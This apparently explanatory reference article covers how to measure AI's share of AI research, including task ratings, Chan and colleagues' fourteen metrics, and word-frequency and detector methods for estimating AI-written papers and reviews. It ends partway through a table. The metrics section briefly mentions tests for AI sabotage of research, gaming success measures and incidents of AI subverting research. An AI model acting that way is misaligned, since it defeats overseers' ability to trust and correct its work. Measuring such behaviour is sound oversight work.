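# Estimating AI's share of AI research from papers, code and surveys

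## Deciding which share of the work to measure

AI research and development is the work of making AI systems. It includes choosing ideas, designing experiments, writing and running code, analysing the results and writing them up. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University (CSET) restricts the term to scientific and engineering work that improves the capabilities of AI systems, while *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) also counts research on safety and security. The wider definition suits measurement better, because people want to know whether AI speeds up safety research as much as other AI research.

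According to the *Technical primer* published in November 2026 by the British government's AI Security Institute, AI agents at the leading companies write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments, and in some projects they propose and test their own ideas. People still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue. Researchers interviewed in 2024 for Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* described their work as a loop of hypothesis, experiment and result. They said that hypotheses come quickly and implementation takes most of the time, though both are crucial. So AI could take over many hours of the work while people still decide what to try.

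In 1965 the mathematician Irving John Good argued that a machine smarter than any human would also be better at designing machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow, as Salvaggio recounts in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). In *When AI builds itself*, the AI company Anthropic reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. In a wider sense, recursive improvement starts earlier, when AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help more, so that gains compound. This wider sense is the natural one for a time series because it comes in degrees.

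### Who wants the number

Governments worry about reacting too late if AI progress speeds up. The AI Security Institute warns that faster progress could outpace the ability to measure capabilities, assess risks and test safety measures. In its report on a July 2025 expert workshop, CSET called automated AI research a potential source of "major strategic surprise" and found that information about it came almost entirely from patchy, voluntary company releases. In October 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed requiring US firms to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, 2026).

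The laboratories need a measure to apply their own safety rules. Chan and colleagues describe a threshold in Anthropic's policy that refers to compressing two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. OpenAI's policy has a threshold for models that help as much as giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Neither is easy to measure directly. The evaluation organisation METR examined Anthropic's position with access to private data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's models of July 15 had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, though METR agreed that catastrophic risk from them was low.

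Forecasters mostly extend trends in things that are easy to count, such as computing power or the length of task an AI system can complete. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review, ranks AI's contribution to AI research as the most direct evidence on whether progress will take off, but cautions that the field may need more automation just to keep up its present pace. CSET is more cautious, because experts who disagree about an intelligence explosion start from different assumptions about how research works, and the same curve may not change either side's view. CSET's workshop still favoured collecting better indicators, which seems right because the present evidence is so thin that almost any systematic series would improve on it.

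### Five quantities from one project

AI's share of AI research is undefined until someone chooses a unit of work, such as sentences, lines of code, tasks or hours. An AI share is the fraction of the work, counted in that unit, that AI does. A target quantity is the exact number a measurement is meant to estimate, with its unit, population and period specified. One example is the AI-written fraction of sentences in the abstracts of machine-learning papers from October 2026. "How much of AI research AI does now" is not a target quantity because it has no stated unit.

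To illustrate the difference, suppose four researchers test a new training method over four weeks. They work a combined 480 hours in the first three weeks, then wait a week for a final training run that needs no attention. Without AI, the project would have taken 600 hours of work. AI replaces 240 of those hours, mostly coding, but the team spends 120 of its 480 hours on the added work of directing the AI and checking its output.

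| Quantity | What happened in the project | Value |
|---|---|---|
| AI share of text | AI wrote 50 of the paper's 250 sentences | 20% |
| AI share of code | AI wrote 8,000 of 10,000 lines | 80% |
| AI share of tasks | AI completed 6 of 20 tasks, with people only supervising | 30% |
| AI share of working hours | AI took over 240 of the 600 hours needed without it | 40% |
| Speed-up | 4 weeks with AI, 4.75 without | 1.19 times |

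All five values correctly describe the same month. An outsider who saw only the paper would report 20%, and one who saw only the code repository would report 80%. If the AI also wrote 10,000 lines of throwaway plotting scripts, its share of code would rise to 90% and the other four values would not change.

Speed-up is the number most people care about, and it needs the most careful treatment. It means how many times faster research proceeds with AI than without it, and it can refer to the speed of the people or of the project. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines the speed-up for people, which it calls "serial labor acceleration". A company has a fourfold acceleration if it would be indifferent between its current AI assistance and having no AI but employees who did everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. By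 that definition, the invented team's acceleration is 600/480, or 1.25. The project's speed-up is only 1.19, because the training run takes a week with or without AI.

Anthropic's real figures vary in much the same way. By May 2026, Claude, the company's model, had written 80% of the company's merged code (code accepted into the shared codebase), and Anthropic said its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they did in 2021–2025. Yet in August the company did not believe its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). A METR note uses the eightfold figure to estimate that the uplift for researchers is plausibly above twofold.

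In November, METR estimated that a year of progress on benchmarks at Anthropic would have taken two years at the earlier pace, and attributed 80% of that acceleration, with substantial uncertainty, to AI assistance. Salvaggio sets this figure beside the 80% of merged code, but a share of a change in pace is unrelated to a share of code, so neither figure confirms the other. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that development is about twice as fast as a year ago, which is different from being twice as fast as it would be without AI.

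Work doesn't speed up in proportion to the share of code AI writes, partly because the slowest remaining step sets the pace. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported that as Claude wrote more code, human review of that code became the constraint at Anthropic. Using AI can even slow work down. METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* summarises a randomised trial in which software developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI tools, but believed the tools had made them faster. The mismatch between perceived and measured speed matters more here than the 19% figure, which comes from early-2025 tools in one particular setting and is no guide to 2026.

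The five quantities also differ in what it takes to observe them. Text and code leave public traces that anyone can count. Counting tasks requires an agreed list of tasks. Measuring hours requires a guess at how long the work would have taken without AI. For example, Epoch AI took some researchers' descriptions in the 2024 interviews to suggest that agents able to pass certain tests might automate half of current working hours. Measuring speed-up requires the same guess for a whole project. The quantities closest to the question are therefore the hardest to measure from outside, and a public series has to start with the easy ones without presenting them as measures of the others.

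### A list of tasks

To study tasks, economists usually turn to O*NET, a US government database of roughly a thousand occupations and the tasks that make up each one. They use it to estimate how many jobs AI might affect. Denain, Kwon and Ho argue in Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) that O*NET doesn't work for AI research because its tasks are far too broad. The closest occupation is "Computer and Information Research Scientists", with fifteen tasks, and the first is to "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software". Nearly everything an AI engineer does fits that description, so we would learn very little from a rating of how far AI has automated that task.

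Their replacement, published in June 2026, covers only the work of a frontier AI company. It has over sixty tasks in six categories, which Envisioning's *O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists as Decide, Design, Build, Run, Analyze and Communicate. Run, for instance, is divided into monitoring training and evaluation runs, keeping the hardware clusters healthy, and keeping the service to users stable. The three split a task if AI would plausibly automate two parts of it at very different times. They divided tasks more finely where the work calls for research "taste", such as deciding whether to scale up a training recipe, because people disagree about how soon AI will have any.

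Each task gets a rating from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. At 0, AI adds nothing. At 1, it is occasionally useful for looking something up or polishing a draft. At 2, it speeds up parts of the task, but a person mostly leads the work and reviews everything. At 3, it does large chunks under close direction, and the person makes the decisions and combines the pieces. At 4, it completes most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises and approves. At 5, it does the whole task with little or no human involvement.

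The invented project's 30% depends on an unstated choice to count only tasks at level 4 or above. If AI did large chunks of another five tasks, counting from level 3 would give 11 of 20, or 55%, for the same work in the same month. Averaging the ratings wouldn't solve the problem, because the step from 1 to 2 may not be as large as the step from 4 to 5. A plain count also treats a ten-minute task and a two-week task alike.

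The ratings are also the three researchers' own judgements, which they call quite subjective. Epoch AI notes that the newsletter that published them does not necessarily reflect the organisation's views. Ratings from staff inside the laboratories would be stronger evidence. A more serious problem is that the list describes how people do research today. An AI system might never need to write a memo of key takeaways for colleagues, and future systems might make progress in ways that the list would miss because they look nothing like the current workflow.

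High ratings on many tasks don't show that an AI can do a researcher's whole job. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked recent frontier models to discover a training technique as good as one from a human-written paper that the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the human technique's gains, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. This is an early result on a single technique, but it is a reason to distinguish AI's share of research tasks from its share of research as a whole.

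### Fourteen metrics and a gap

Chan and colleagues took a broader approach in March 2026. They wanted to track both the extent of automation and its effects on the pace of AI progress and on people's ability to oversee the work. Their fourteen metrics fall into four groups.

Five are experimental:

- AI performance on research tasks, such as replicating a machine-learning paper
- the performance of AI alone, people alone and mixed teams on such tasks
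- how often a company's oversight catches an AI system under instructions to sabotage research
- tests for misaligned behaviour, such as sabotage or gaming the measure of success
- the yearly fall in the computing power needed to reach a fixed benchmark score

Two of the metrics rely on surveys. One survey asks researchers how they use AI and how much time it saves them, and the other asks how much AI influenced high-stakes decisions such as launching a training run. The three operational metrics track the work as it happens: software records how researchers divide their time, reviewers record defects in AI-generated output, grouped by how closely people had checked it, and the company counts incidents in which AI systems tried to subvert the research.

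The last four are organisational. They cover the number of researchers and the spread of their performance, the division of computing power among activities, the actions AI systems may take without human approval, and the capital share of spending:

$$\text{capital share} = \frac{\text{compute costs for R\&D}}{\text{total R\&D spending}} \times 100$$

If AI replaces paid labour, the capital share should rise. But it also rises when a company pays for a bigger training run. Most of the fourteen metrics have some ambiguity of this kind, so Chan and colleagues recommend reading them together.

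Outsiders can measure a few of these. Benchmark results are often public, and Chan and colleagues suggest that third parties start by estimating headcount and the use of computing power from public sources. Most of the rest require a company's cooperation. Companies have reasons to withhold the data, and Chan and colleagues point out that companies could also understate automation for fear of government intervention. Even a company that cooperates may keep much of the evidence private. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR access to private data and let it publish its highest-level conclusions, but redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

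None of the fourteen metrics estimates AI's share from the text of papers or from their references. A series built on public collections of papers and code would fill that gap. Anyone could recompute it, no company could redact it, and one method would apply to every organisation that publishes. It could also cover the years before AI writing tools, because old papers and code keep their dates, whereas nobody can now survey researchers as they were in 2021. However, the series would cover only published work, and the leading laboratories keep much of their work private.

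### One document or a whole collection

A public series would need only a corpus-level estimate, which gives the AI-written fraction of a whole collection of papers without establishing who wrote any particular one. Such an estimate is much easier to make than a judgment about a single paper, where a mistake can amount to a false accusation.

Suppose AI wrote 100 of 1,000 papers. A detector flags 70% of AI-written papers and, by mistake, 10% of human-written ones. It flags 70 of the first kind and 90 of the second, 160 in all. More than half of the flagged authors wrote their own papers, so the detector is useless for accusing anyone, and the raw count of 16% overstates the true share of 10%. But if the two error rates are known, the share follows from the total. Write α for the AI-written fraction:

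$$0.16 = 0.70\,\alpha + 0.10\,(1-\alpha), \qquad \alpha = \frac{0.16-0.10}{0.70-0.10} = 0.10$$

The errors that make individual verdicts unreliable cancel out in the estimate for the whole collection. The calculation works equally well with the frequency of a telltale word in place of a detector's flags. But it depends on both rates, 70% and 10%, and if either is wrong, α will be wrong too, however many papers the collection holds.

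## Estimating how much of a collection of papers was written with AI

In practice, researchers don't know the two rates in advance. They estimate them from reference text, some known to be written by humans and some by AI, by measuring how often each source uses each word. They then use these frequencies to estimate α, also called the mixture fraction.

*Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (Liang, Izzo and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for estimating how much of a collection of texts was written with AI, which later studies have reused. Liang, Izzo and colleagues applied it to peer reviews at AI conferences, in which researchers assess each other's submitted papers. They estimated α, the share of sentences that an AI model wrote or substantially changed.

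### Building the reference text

For the human half, Liang and colleagues took about 40,000 reviews from the 2018 to 2022 editions of ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. They could treat all of this text as human because ChatGPT was not released until 30 November 2022. For the AI half, they had a language model review papers using the instructions that human reviewers had received. Matching the two halves is important because if the human reviews discussed robots and the AI reviews discussed translation, the word "robotic" would look like a mark of human authorship.

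They then calculated what share of the sentences in each half contained each word. They used only adjectives, which gave steadier estimates than other parts of speech, and dropped technical terms that authors had listed as keywords. Some adjectives are much more common in one source than in the other. In the ICLR 2024 reviews, the first after ChatGPT's release, a sentence was 9.8 times as likely as before to contain "commendable" and 34.7 times as likely to contain "meticulous".

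Let p(t) be the share of human sentences that contain the word t at least once, and q(t) the share of AI sentences that do. The probability that the human source produces a sentence x with a particular pattern of present and absent words is then

$$P(x) = \prod_{t \in x} p(t) \times \prod_{t \notin x} \bigl(1 - p(t)\bigr)$$

and Q(x), the probability for the AI source, is the same expression with q in place of p.

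Suppose the vocabulary has only two words. The first appears in 1% of human sentences and 10% of AI sentences, and the second in 2% and 8%. A sentence with the first word but not the second has probability P = 0.01 × 0.98 = 0.0098 in human text and Q = 0.10 × 0.92 = 0.092 in AI text, so it is about nine times as common in AI text. A sentence with neither word has P = 0.970 and Q = 0.828, which is slight evidence of a human author. Most sentences contain no telltale words, so this slight evidence adds up over a large collection.

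Multiplying the probabilities treats words as independent, which they aren't in real prose. The formula also ignores how many times a word occurs in x. Liang and colleagues accepted these simplifications because nobody could estimate the probability of every possible sentence directly, and they used tests with known answers to check whether the simplifications reduced accuracy.

### Finding α

If a fraction α of the sentences comes from the AI source, the probability of seeing sentence x is (1 − α)P(x) + αQ(x). The log-likelihood of the whole collection of n sentences adds up the logarithms:

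$$\mathcal{L}(\alpha) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\bigl[(1-\alpha)\,P(x_i) + \alpha\,Q(x_i)\bigr]$$

The estimate is the α that maximizes this sum, which gives the mixture under which the observed text is most probable.

The calculation is easy to follow with one word. Take the word in 1% of human and 10% of AI sentences, and suppose that 280 of 10,000 new sentences contain it, or 2.8%. The log-likelihood becomes

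$$\mathcal{L}(\alpha) = 280\,\log(0.01 + 0.09\alpha) + 9{,}720\,\log(0.99 - 0.09\alpha)$$

It is −1,296.2 at α = 10%, −1,277.2 at 20% and −1,289.6 at 30%. The peak is exactly at 20%, where the mixture would produce the word in 2.8% of sentences. With a single word, the same answer comes from simple proportion:

$$\alpha = \frac{0.028 - 0.010}{0.100 - 0.010} = 0.20$$

The standard error, which measures how far chance alone would typically move the estimate, is

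$$\frac{\sqrt{0.028 \times 0.972 / 10{,}000}}{0.10 - 0.01} \approx 0.018$$

or 1.8 percentage points, so a 95% interval would run from about 16% to 24%. A million sentences would cut the error to 0.18 points, and using hundreds of adjectives instead of one would cut it further.

Errors in the reference frequencies can distort the estimate far more. Suppose the AI sentences in the new text came from different prompts or a different model, so that 6.1% of them actually contained the word. The true α would then be 0.018/0.051, or 35%, not 20%. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) describes a similar real case, in which two groups used this kind of model on computer-science abstracts from early 2024 and got 18% and 35%. It attributes the difference to the prompts and models each group used to make its AI text.

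Authors use AI in different ways, so no single prompt is correct. Having a model write a whole review imitates one kind of user. Kusumegi (2025) describes a study that had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023, which imitates an author who already has a draft. Each prompt implies a slightly different definition of "AI-written", so a time series should use the same prompt throughout or report results for several side by side.

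### Testing the method on known mixtures

To test the method, Liang and colleagues mixed human and AI reviews at known values of α from 0 to 25% and compared the estimates with those values. The human reviews came from conferences that the reference text did not cover. The error stayed below 1.8 percentage points for ICLR 2023 and NeurIPS 2022, another large machine-learning conference, and below 2.4 points for the robotics conference CoRL. The best detector that judged one text at a time was off by as much as 6.2 points on ICLR reviews and 11.2 points elsewhere.

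Two further tests showed which uses of AI the estimate picks up. When ChatGPT only corrected typos and grammar in human reviews, α rose slightly. When it expanded a bare outline into a full review, the method classified nearly all of the result as AI text. So a high α could come from reviewers who made up their own minds, jotted down bullet points and had the model write the paragraphs.

Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) extended the method from reviews to papers in *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers*, and tested it under harder conditions. They learned the word frequencies from 2020 papers and tested on papers from January to November 2022, so that human writing had at least a year to change. True α again ranged from 0 to 25%, and the error stayed below 3.5 percentage points.

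The AI text in the test mixtures came from the researchers' own prompts, so the tests provide little evidence of accuracy on text from the prompts that real authors use. In the earlier work, however, reference text from one prompt did give accurate results on text from another. The tests also only cover mixtures with up to 25% AI text, and many estimates for 2025 and 2026 are higher. Anyone extending the series should repeat the test up to α = 100%.

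### Results up to 2024

The table gives the 2024 study's estimates for AI conference reviews. The middle column shows the conference's last edition before ChatGPT, when the true value should have been close to zero.

| Conference | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2024 | 1.6% | 10.6% |
| NeurIPS 2023 | 1.9% | 9.1% |
| CoRL 2023 | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| EMNLP 2023 (language processing) | no data | 16.9% |

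An estimate of around 2% therefore can't be distinguished from zero. Liang and colleagues found no significant rise in α among reviews for the *Nature* family of journals. At the conferences, α was higher in reviews submitted within three days of the deadline and in reviews by people who expressed low confidence.

The group's first results for papers appeared in April 2024. The news report *Scientists increasingly using AI* gives their estimates of the share written with AI as 6.3 to 17.5%, depending on the field, with the highest figure for sentences in computer-science abstracts in February 2024. The 2025 update covered 1.12 million papers up to September 2024, most of them from arXiv, a server where researchers post papers before or alongside formal publication. Liang and colleagues estimated that by that month, 22.5% of sentences in computer-science abstracts and 19.6% in introductions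 were written with AI. Their estimates for mathematics were only 7.7% and 4.1%.

The published 95% interval for the 22.5% estimate, 21.7 to 23.3%, covers only sampling error. The validation error of up to 3.5 points is several times the interval's 0.8-point margin, and the choice of prompt had made a twofold difference on similar abstracts a few months earlier. The steady rise from 2.4% in November 2022 is therefore much better established than the exact level at any date.

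Within computer-science papers, the estimated share of AI-written text was higher in abstracts, introductions, related work and conclusions than in the sections on methods and experiments. This matters for anyone studying AI's role in research and not just in writing, because the sections with the highest estimates are the furthest from the experimental work.

### Measuring excess vocabulary

The AI reference text is the weakest part of the mixture method, because someone has to guess the prompts. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, avoided the need for it by borrowing an idea from studies of excess mortality, which compare deaths during a pandemic with the number expected from earlier years. The journal version appeared in *Science Advances* in 2025.

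One study used 15.1 million biomedical abstracts from PubMed, dated 2010 to 2024. For each word, it calculated the share of each year's abstracts containing that word, then extended a straight line through the 2021 and 2022 shares to project the 2024 share. A word's excess is its actual 2024 share minus the projected one. The share of abstracts containing "potential" was 5.2 percentage points higher than projected. "Delves" was still rare, but its share was 28 times the projected one.

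Vocabulary changes every year, so Kobak and colleagues repeated the analysis for earlier years. From 2013 to 2019, no word exceeded its projection by more than one percentage point. The Covid pandemic brought a burst of new words, nearly all of them about the subject matter, such as "lockdown" and "coronavirus". In 2024, 379 of the 454 excess words were style words, and two thirds of those were verbs. A medical discovery is unlikely to make thousands of unrelated authors start writing "underscores" in the same year.

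A word's excess gives a lower bound on the share of abstracts that went through an AI model. If 5.2% of abstracts contain "potential" only because of AI, AI must have processed at least 5.2% of abstracts. The true share is probably higher, since an AI model can edit an abstract without using "potential", and some of the abstracts it edits would have contained the word anyway. In the one-word example above, the excess is 2.8 − 1.0 = 1.8 points, less than a tenth of the true share of 20%.

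Combining words brings the lower bound closer to the true share. Kobak and colleagues counted abstracts that contain at least one word from a set. A set of 291 rarer words gave an excess of 13.6 points, and a separate set of ten common words, including "crucial", "insights" and "notably", gave 13.4. They averaged the two and concluded that AI had processed at least 13.5% of 2024 abstracts.

The bound was about 5% for Britain and Australia, about 20% for China and for computational fields, and 41% for computational papers from China. Kobak and colleagues warn that some of this variation may not reflect real differences in use, because native English speakers may use AI just as often but be better at noticing and deleting the words it overuses. They suspect that the true overall share is closer to the highest bounds, where authors make the least effort to remove such words.

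### From a lower bound to an estimate

In August 2026, Holzwarth and colleagues, a group that includes two of the same researchers, turned the lower bound into something close to a direct estimate. Write β for the share of papers that AI helped to write, h for the share of human papers that contain a marker word, and a for the share of AI-assisted papers that do. The share actually observed, s, is then

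$$s = (1-\beta)\,h + \beta\,a, \qquad \beta = \frac{s-h}{a-h} \;\ge\; \frac{s-h}{1-h} \;\ge\; s-h$$

This is the formula from the one-word example. Finding a requires making AI reference text. But a can't be more than 1, so replacing it with 1 gives the middle expression, a better lower bound than the plain excess s − h. In December 2025, for example, 50% of the biomedical abstracts studied contained "these", against a projected 33%. The excess is 17 points, and the improved bound is 0.17/0.67, or 25%.

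The improved bound is close to β if nearly every AI-assisted paper contains at least one marker word, because a is then close to 1. So Holzwarth and colleagues searched for a set of words large enough for this to be true. Suppose that 60% of human papers and 98% of AI-assisted papers contain a word from the set, and that β is 50%. The observed share will be 79%. The plain excess is only 19 points, but the improved bound is 0.19/0.40, or 47.5%. If the set is too large, almost every human paper will also contain one of the words, and a tiny error in h will then cause a large error in the estimate. In simulations with a known β, their procedure was never off by more than two points.

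They applied it to 1.19 million full-text papers in PubMed Central, an open-access archive of biomedical research, projecting human word use forward from 2018–2022. They estimated that 19% of papers showed signs of AI assistance in 2023, 52% in 2024 and 77% in 2025, reaching 89% in December 2025. On 2024 abstracts, the new method gave 31%, compared with the 13.5% bound. *90%的生物医学论文有AI辅助迹象* (王, 2026) reports that Kobak, an author of both studies, at first suspected a mistake in the calculation.

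The result still depends on the projection, which becomes less reliable each year as authors pick up AI phrases or learn to avoid them. Holzwarth and colleagues used a fixed set of words to compare countries. The share of papers with at least one of these words rose from 83% in 2022 to 95% in 2025, and the estimate of 68% implies a projection that about 84% of human-written papers would contain one. If that share had instead risen to 88%, the estimate would be 0.07/0.12, or 58%. A four-point error in the projection would therefore change the estimate by about ten points, which is a real weakness but far too little to bring 68% down to the 12–16% that simpler frequency gaps had given for 2024.

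The 2025 estimate was 85% for South Korea and 28% for Britain. It was 72% for countries where most people are not native English speakers and 37% for countries where most are. If the mix of these two groups in a collection changes over time, its overall share will change even if no author uses AI any differently.

### Why the published figures differ so much

For *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025), Gray searched the full text of papers from all fields in the Dimensions database for words that AI models favour. He concluded that AI tools had probably played a part in more than 10% of 2024 papers, up from an earlier estimate of at least 1% for 2023. In *The diffusion of large language models in published academic articles*, Siler (2026) put the figure for 2025 at 57%.

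Both studies count papers with any sign of AI in the full text, so a difference in units doesn't explain this gap. Holzwarth and colleagues list Siler's estimates as 12% for 2023, 36% for 2024 and 57% for 2025, so the extra year accounts for 21 points of the gap. For 2024, they list Gray's estimate as 12%, a third of Siler's. The collections differ, since Siler's covers the publishers Elsevier, MDPI, Frontiers and PLoS, but the difference in methods probably matters more.

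Gray's figure is a plain excess, so it understates the true share. Siler calculated how many marker words each paper uses per thousand words and compared the distribution of these rates before and after 2022. The estimate is the part of the new distribution that doesn't overlap with the old one. It would equal the true share if human and AI-assisted papers never had the same rate, but they sometimes do, so it is also too low. If the distributions for human and AI-assisted papers overlapped by a fifth, for instance, an estimate of 57% would correspond to a true share of 0.57/0.8, or 71%.

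Sentence-based figures look so much lower than paper-based ones because they count different units. Suppose AI modified 22.5% of the sentences in a set of ten-sentence abstracts, so α is 22.5%. If each abstract were either entirely AI-modified or entirely human, 22.5% of abstracts would show signs of AI. With the same α but the AI-modified sentences scattered at random, 1 − 0.775¹⁰, or 92%, of abstracts would contain at least one.

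Holzwarth and colleagues' results fall between these extremes. For December 2025, they found signs of AI in 89% of whole papers but in only 40% of random 255-word passages from them. A typical paper is about twenty such passages long, so if AI use were spread evenly, practically every paper would show it. AI use must therefore be concentrated in some papers and some parts of papers. They found signs of AI in 68% of such passages from discussion sections but only 32% of those from methods sections, which fits the pattern in computer science.

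A third reason estimates disagree is that methods differ in how much AI involvement they count. In *Fine-Grained Detection of AI-Generated Writing in the Biomedical Literature*, Richard She ran the commercial detector Pangram on articles from 13 major biomedical journals. It classed at least one passage as AI-written in 12.4% of articles from 2025 and almost none from 2021–2024. The excess-vocabulary estimate for 2025, also measured as a share of articles and in a similar field, was 77%. Selective journals may have less AI text, but a sixfold gap suggests that the detector flags passages a model largely wrote, while excess words also appear when a model only polished someone's draft.

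| Source | What the figure counts | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | sentences in computer-science abstracts | September 2024 | 22.5% |
| Kobak and colleagues | biomedical abstracts, lower bound | 2024 | 13.5% |
| Gray | papers in all fields, plain excess | 2024 | over 10% |
| Siler | papers from four publishers | 2025 | 57% |
| Holzwarth and colleagues | biomedical papers with any sign of AI | 2025 | 77% |
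| Holzwarth and colleagues | 255-word passages from those papers | 2025 | 36% |
| She | biomedical papers with an AI-written passage | 2025 | 12.4% |

Figures from different rows can't be read as a trend. Comparing Gray's 10% with Holzwarth and colleagues' 77% would suggest that AI use grew more than sevenfold in a year, but Holzwarth and colleagues' own series grew by about half, from 52% to 77%.

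### AI papers in 2025 and 2026

The newest figures for AI papers come from *MELD* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026), which trained a detector on millions of texts, including human passages from before 2021 paired with AI rewrites of them. It then scored 5.7 million sections from 1.3 million arXiv papers in all fields, up to July 2026. It flagged a section if it scored higher than 99% of comparable sections from 2016–2022, so by construction about 1% of human text is flagged.

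To estimate α, we need to correct the flagged share for the detector's errors, as in the example at the start of this reference. In the first seven months of 2026, the detector flagged 25.4% of sections. If it detects 98% of AI text, as it did for one unfamiliar family of models, α is (0.254 − 0.01)/(0.98 − 0.01), or 25%. If it detects only half, because authors edit the model's output, α is 50%. The figure of half is hypothetical, but edited text is a real problem for the detector, which ranked an AI text above a human one only 82% of the time on a benchmark of AI text that experts had edited.

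Li and colleagues also report where each year's median section would rank among the older sections, which avoids the threshold problem. The 2026 median ranked at the 89.5th percentile, so half of the 2026 sections had a score that only 10.5% of the older sections reached. Holzwarth and colleagues' improved bound applies to scores as well as words, and gives a lower bound of (0.50 − 0.105)/(1 − 0.105), or 44%. The last column of the table gives this bound for each year.

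| Year | Flagged sections | Percentile of the middle section | Implied minimum AI share of sections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.9% | 54.3 | 8% |
| 2023 | 4.1% | 60.9 | 18% |
| 2024 | 10.5% | 71.0 | 30% |
| 2025 | 23.0% | 85.2 | 41% |
| 2026 (to July) | 25.4% | 89.5 | 44% |

The 8% in the 2022 row must be mainly ordinary change in human style, because ChatGPT did not exist for most of that year. The later rows probably include some of this change too. The column also can't go above 50%, because it uses only the middle of the distribution, so its levelling off in 2026 doesn't show that AI use has levelled off.

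Li and colleagues give the probability that a 2026 section scores higher than an older one from the same arXiv category. It is 81.6% for artificial intelligence, 78.6% for machine learning, 82.4% for language processing and 82.7% for computer vision. If human style hadn't changed, a human-written 2026 section would score higher half the time, and an AI-assisted one would do so at most every time. If α is the share of 2026 sections written with AI, the probability is therefore at most 0.5(1 − α) + α, so α is at least twice the probability minus one. This lower bound is between 57% and 65% for the four AI categories and 32% for theoretical high-energy physics.

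These are the highest figures for AI papers so far, and they count any AI involvement strong enough to move the detector's score. The detector classed most of the flagged sections as polished or paraphrased, and fewer than 2% as generated from scratch. So most sections in AI papers probably now pass through an AI model, but that is far from AI writing most of the papers.

In the artificial-intelligence category, the flagged share fell from 47% in January 2026 to 30% in June. It seems unlikely that a third of the AI researchers who used AI for writing gave it up in five months. Li and colleagues suggest that newer models write differently. They base this on another of the detector's measures, of how unfamiliar a text is, which changed at the same time. Anyone relying on this detector alone would have recorded a steep decline in AI use.

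Other methods give similar estimates in other fields. *AI in journals, conferences, and submissions* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) estimates that 25–50% of economics working papers contained AI writing by summer 2026.

### AI conference reviews in 2025 and 2026

Li and colleagues' detector flagged 38.6% of review summaries for ICLR 2025, compared with 23.0% of arXiv sections in the same year. They used only the summary field because conferences keep changing the rest of the form, which can shift the scores even when authorship hasn't changed. The calculation from the table above gives a minimum AI share of 5% for ICLR 2023, whose reviews predate ChatGPT, then 28% for 2024 and 43% for 2025. For NeurIPS, the minimum rises from 20% in 2023 to 43% in 2025. Liang and colleagues' estimate of 10.6% for ICLR 2024 is compatible with the 28% because it measures the share of sentences and largely ignores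 light editing.

Pangram Labs, which makes the Pangram detector, estimated that AI had fully generated about 21% of the official reviews for ICLR 2026, a figure cited in *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026). Full generation is a much stricter condition than AI assistance, so this figure is not evidence of a fall from 38.6%. Detectors of this type tend to miss reviews in which a person made the judgements and a model improved the prose. *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews* (2026) gives this as a reason its own percentages probably understate AI-assisted reviewing.

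Some AI reviews are now official. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes how the organisers of the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence had an AI system write one clearly labelled review for each of 22,977 submissions in less than a day. If each paper also had three human reviewers, AI would account for a quarter of the reviews even without any use by those reviewers. The labelled reviews can be counted directly, without statistical estimation, and a data series should show them separately from the AI text that reviewers submit under their own names.

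## Keeping the text estimate valid as models and writers change

The one-word example assumed that 1% of human sentences and 10% of AI sentences contain the word. Such figures come from one set of old papers and one AI model, but researchers apply them to papers written years later with other models. Drift, a change in how people or AI models write, makes the old reference text misleading and can change the estimate even when AI use stays the same.

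### How large the errors are

Keep the true α at 20%, and suppose that authors switch to a newer model that uses the word in only 5.5% of sentences. The word now appears in 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 5.5% = 1.9% of all sentences. With the old reference text, the estimate is

$$\hat\alpha = \frac{0.019 - 0.010}{0.100 - 0.010} = 0.10$$

so AI use seems to have halved. Now suppose instead that the model stays the same but human writers pick up the word and use it in 2% of their sentences. It appears in 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 10% = 3.6% of all sentences, and the estimate rises to 0.026/0.090, or 29%.

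Each error is about five times the standard error of 1.8 points. A larger sample would not reduce these errors, so drift can make an estimate wrong even when its confidence interval is narrow.

If human use of the word changes by Δp and AI use by Δq, the error in the estimate is

$$\hat\alpha - \alpha = \frac{(1-\alpha)\,\Delta p + \alpha\,\Delta q}{q - p}$$

Changes in human writing distort the estimate most when AI use is rare, while changes in the models distort it most when AI use is common. At a true α of 80%, the newer model would lower the estimate by 40 points, while the change in human writing would raise it by only 2. AI use is now common in AI papers, so changes in the models are the bigger risk for a series that continues into 2026.

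| What changes while the true α stays at 20% | Sentences with the word | Estimate | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.8% | 20% | |
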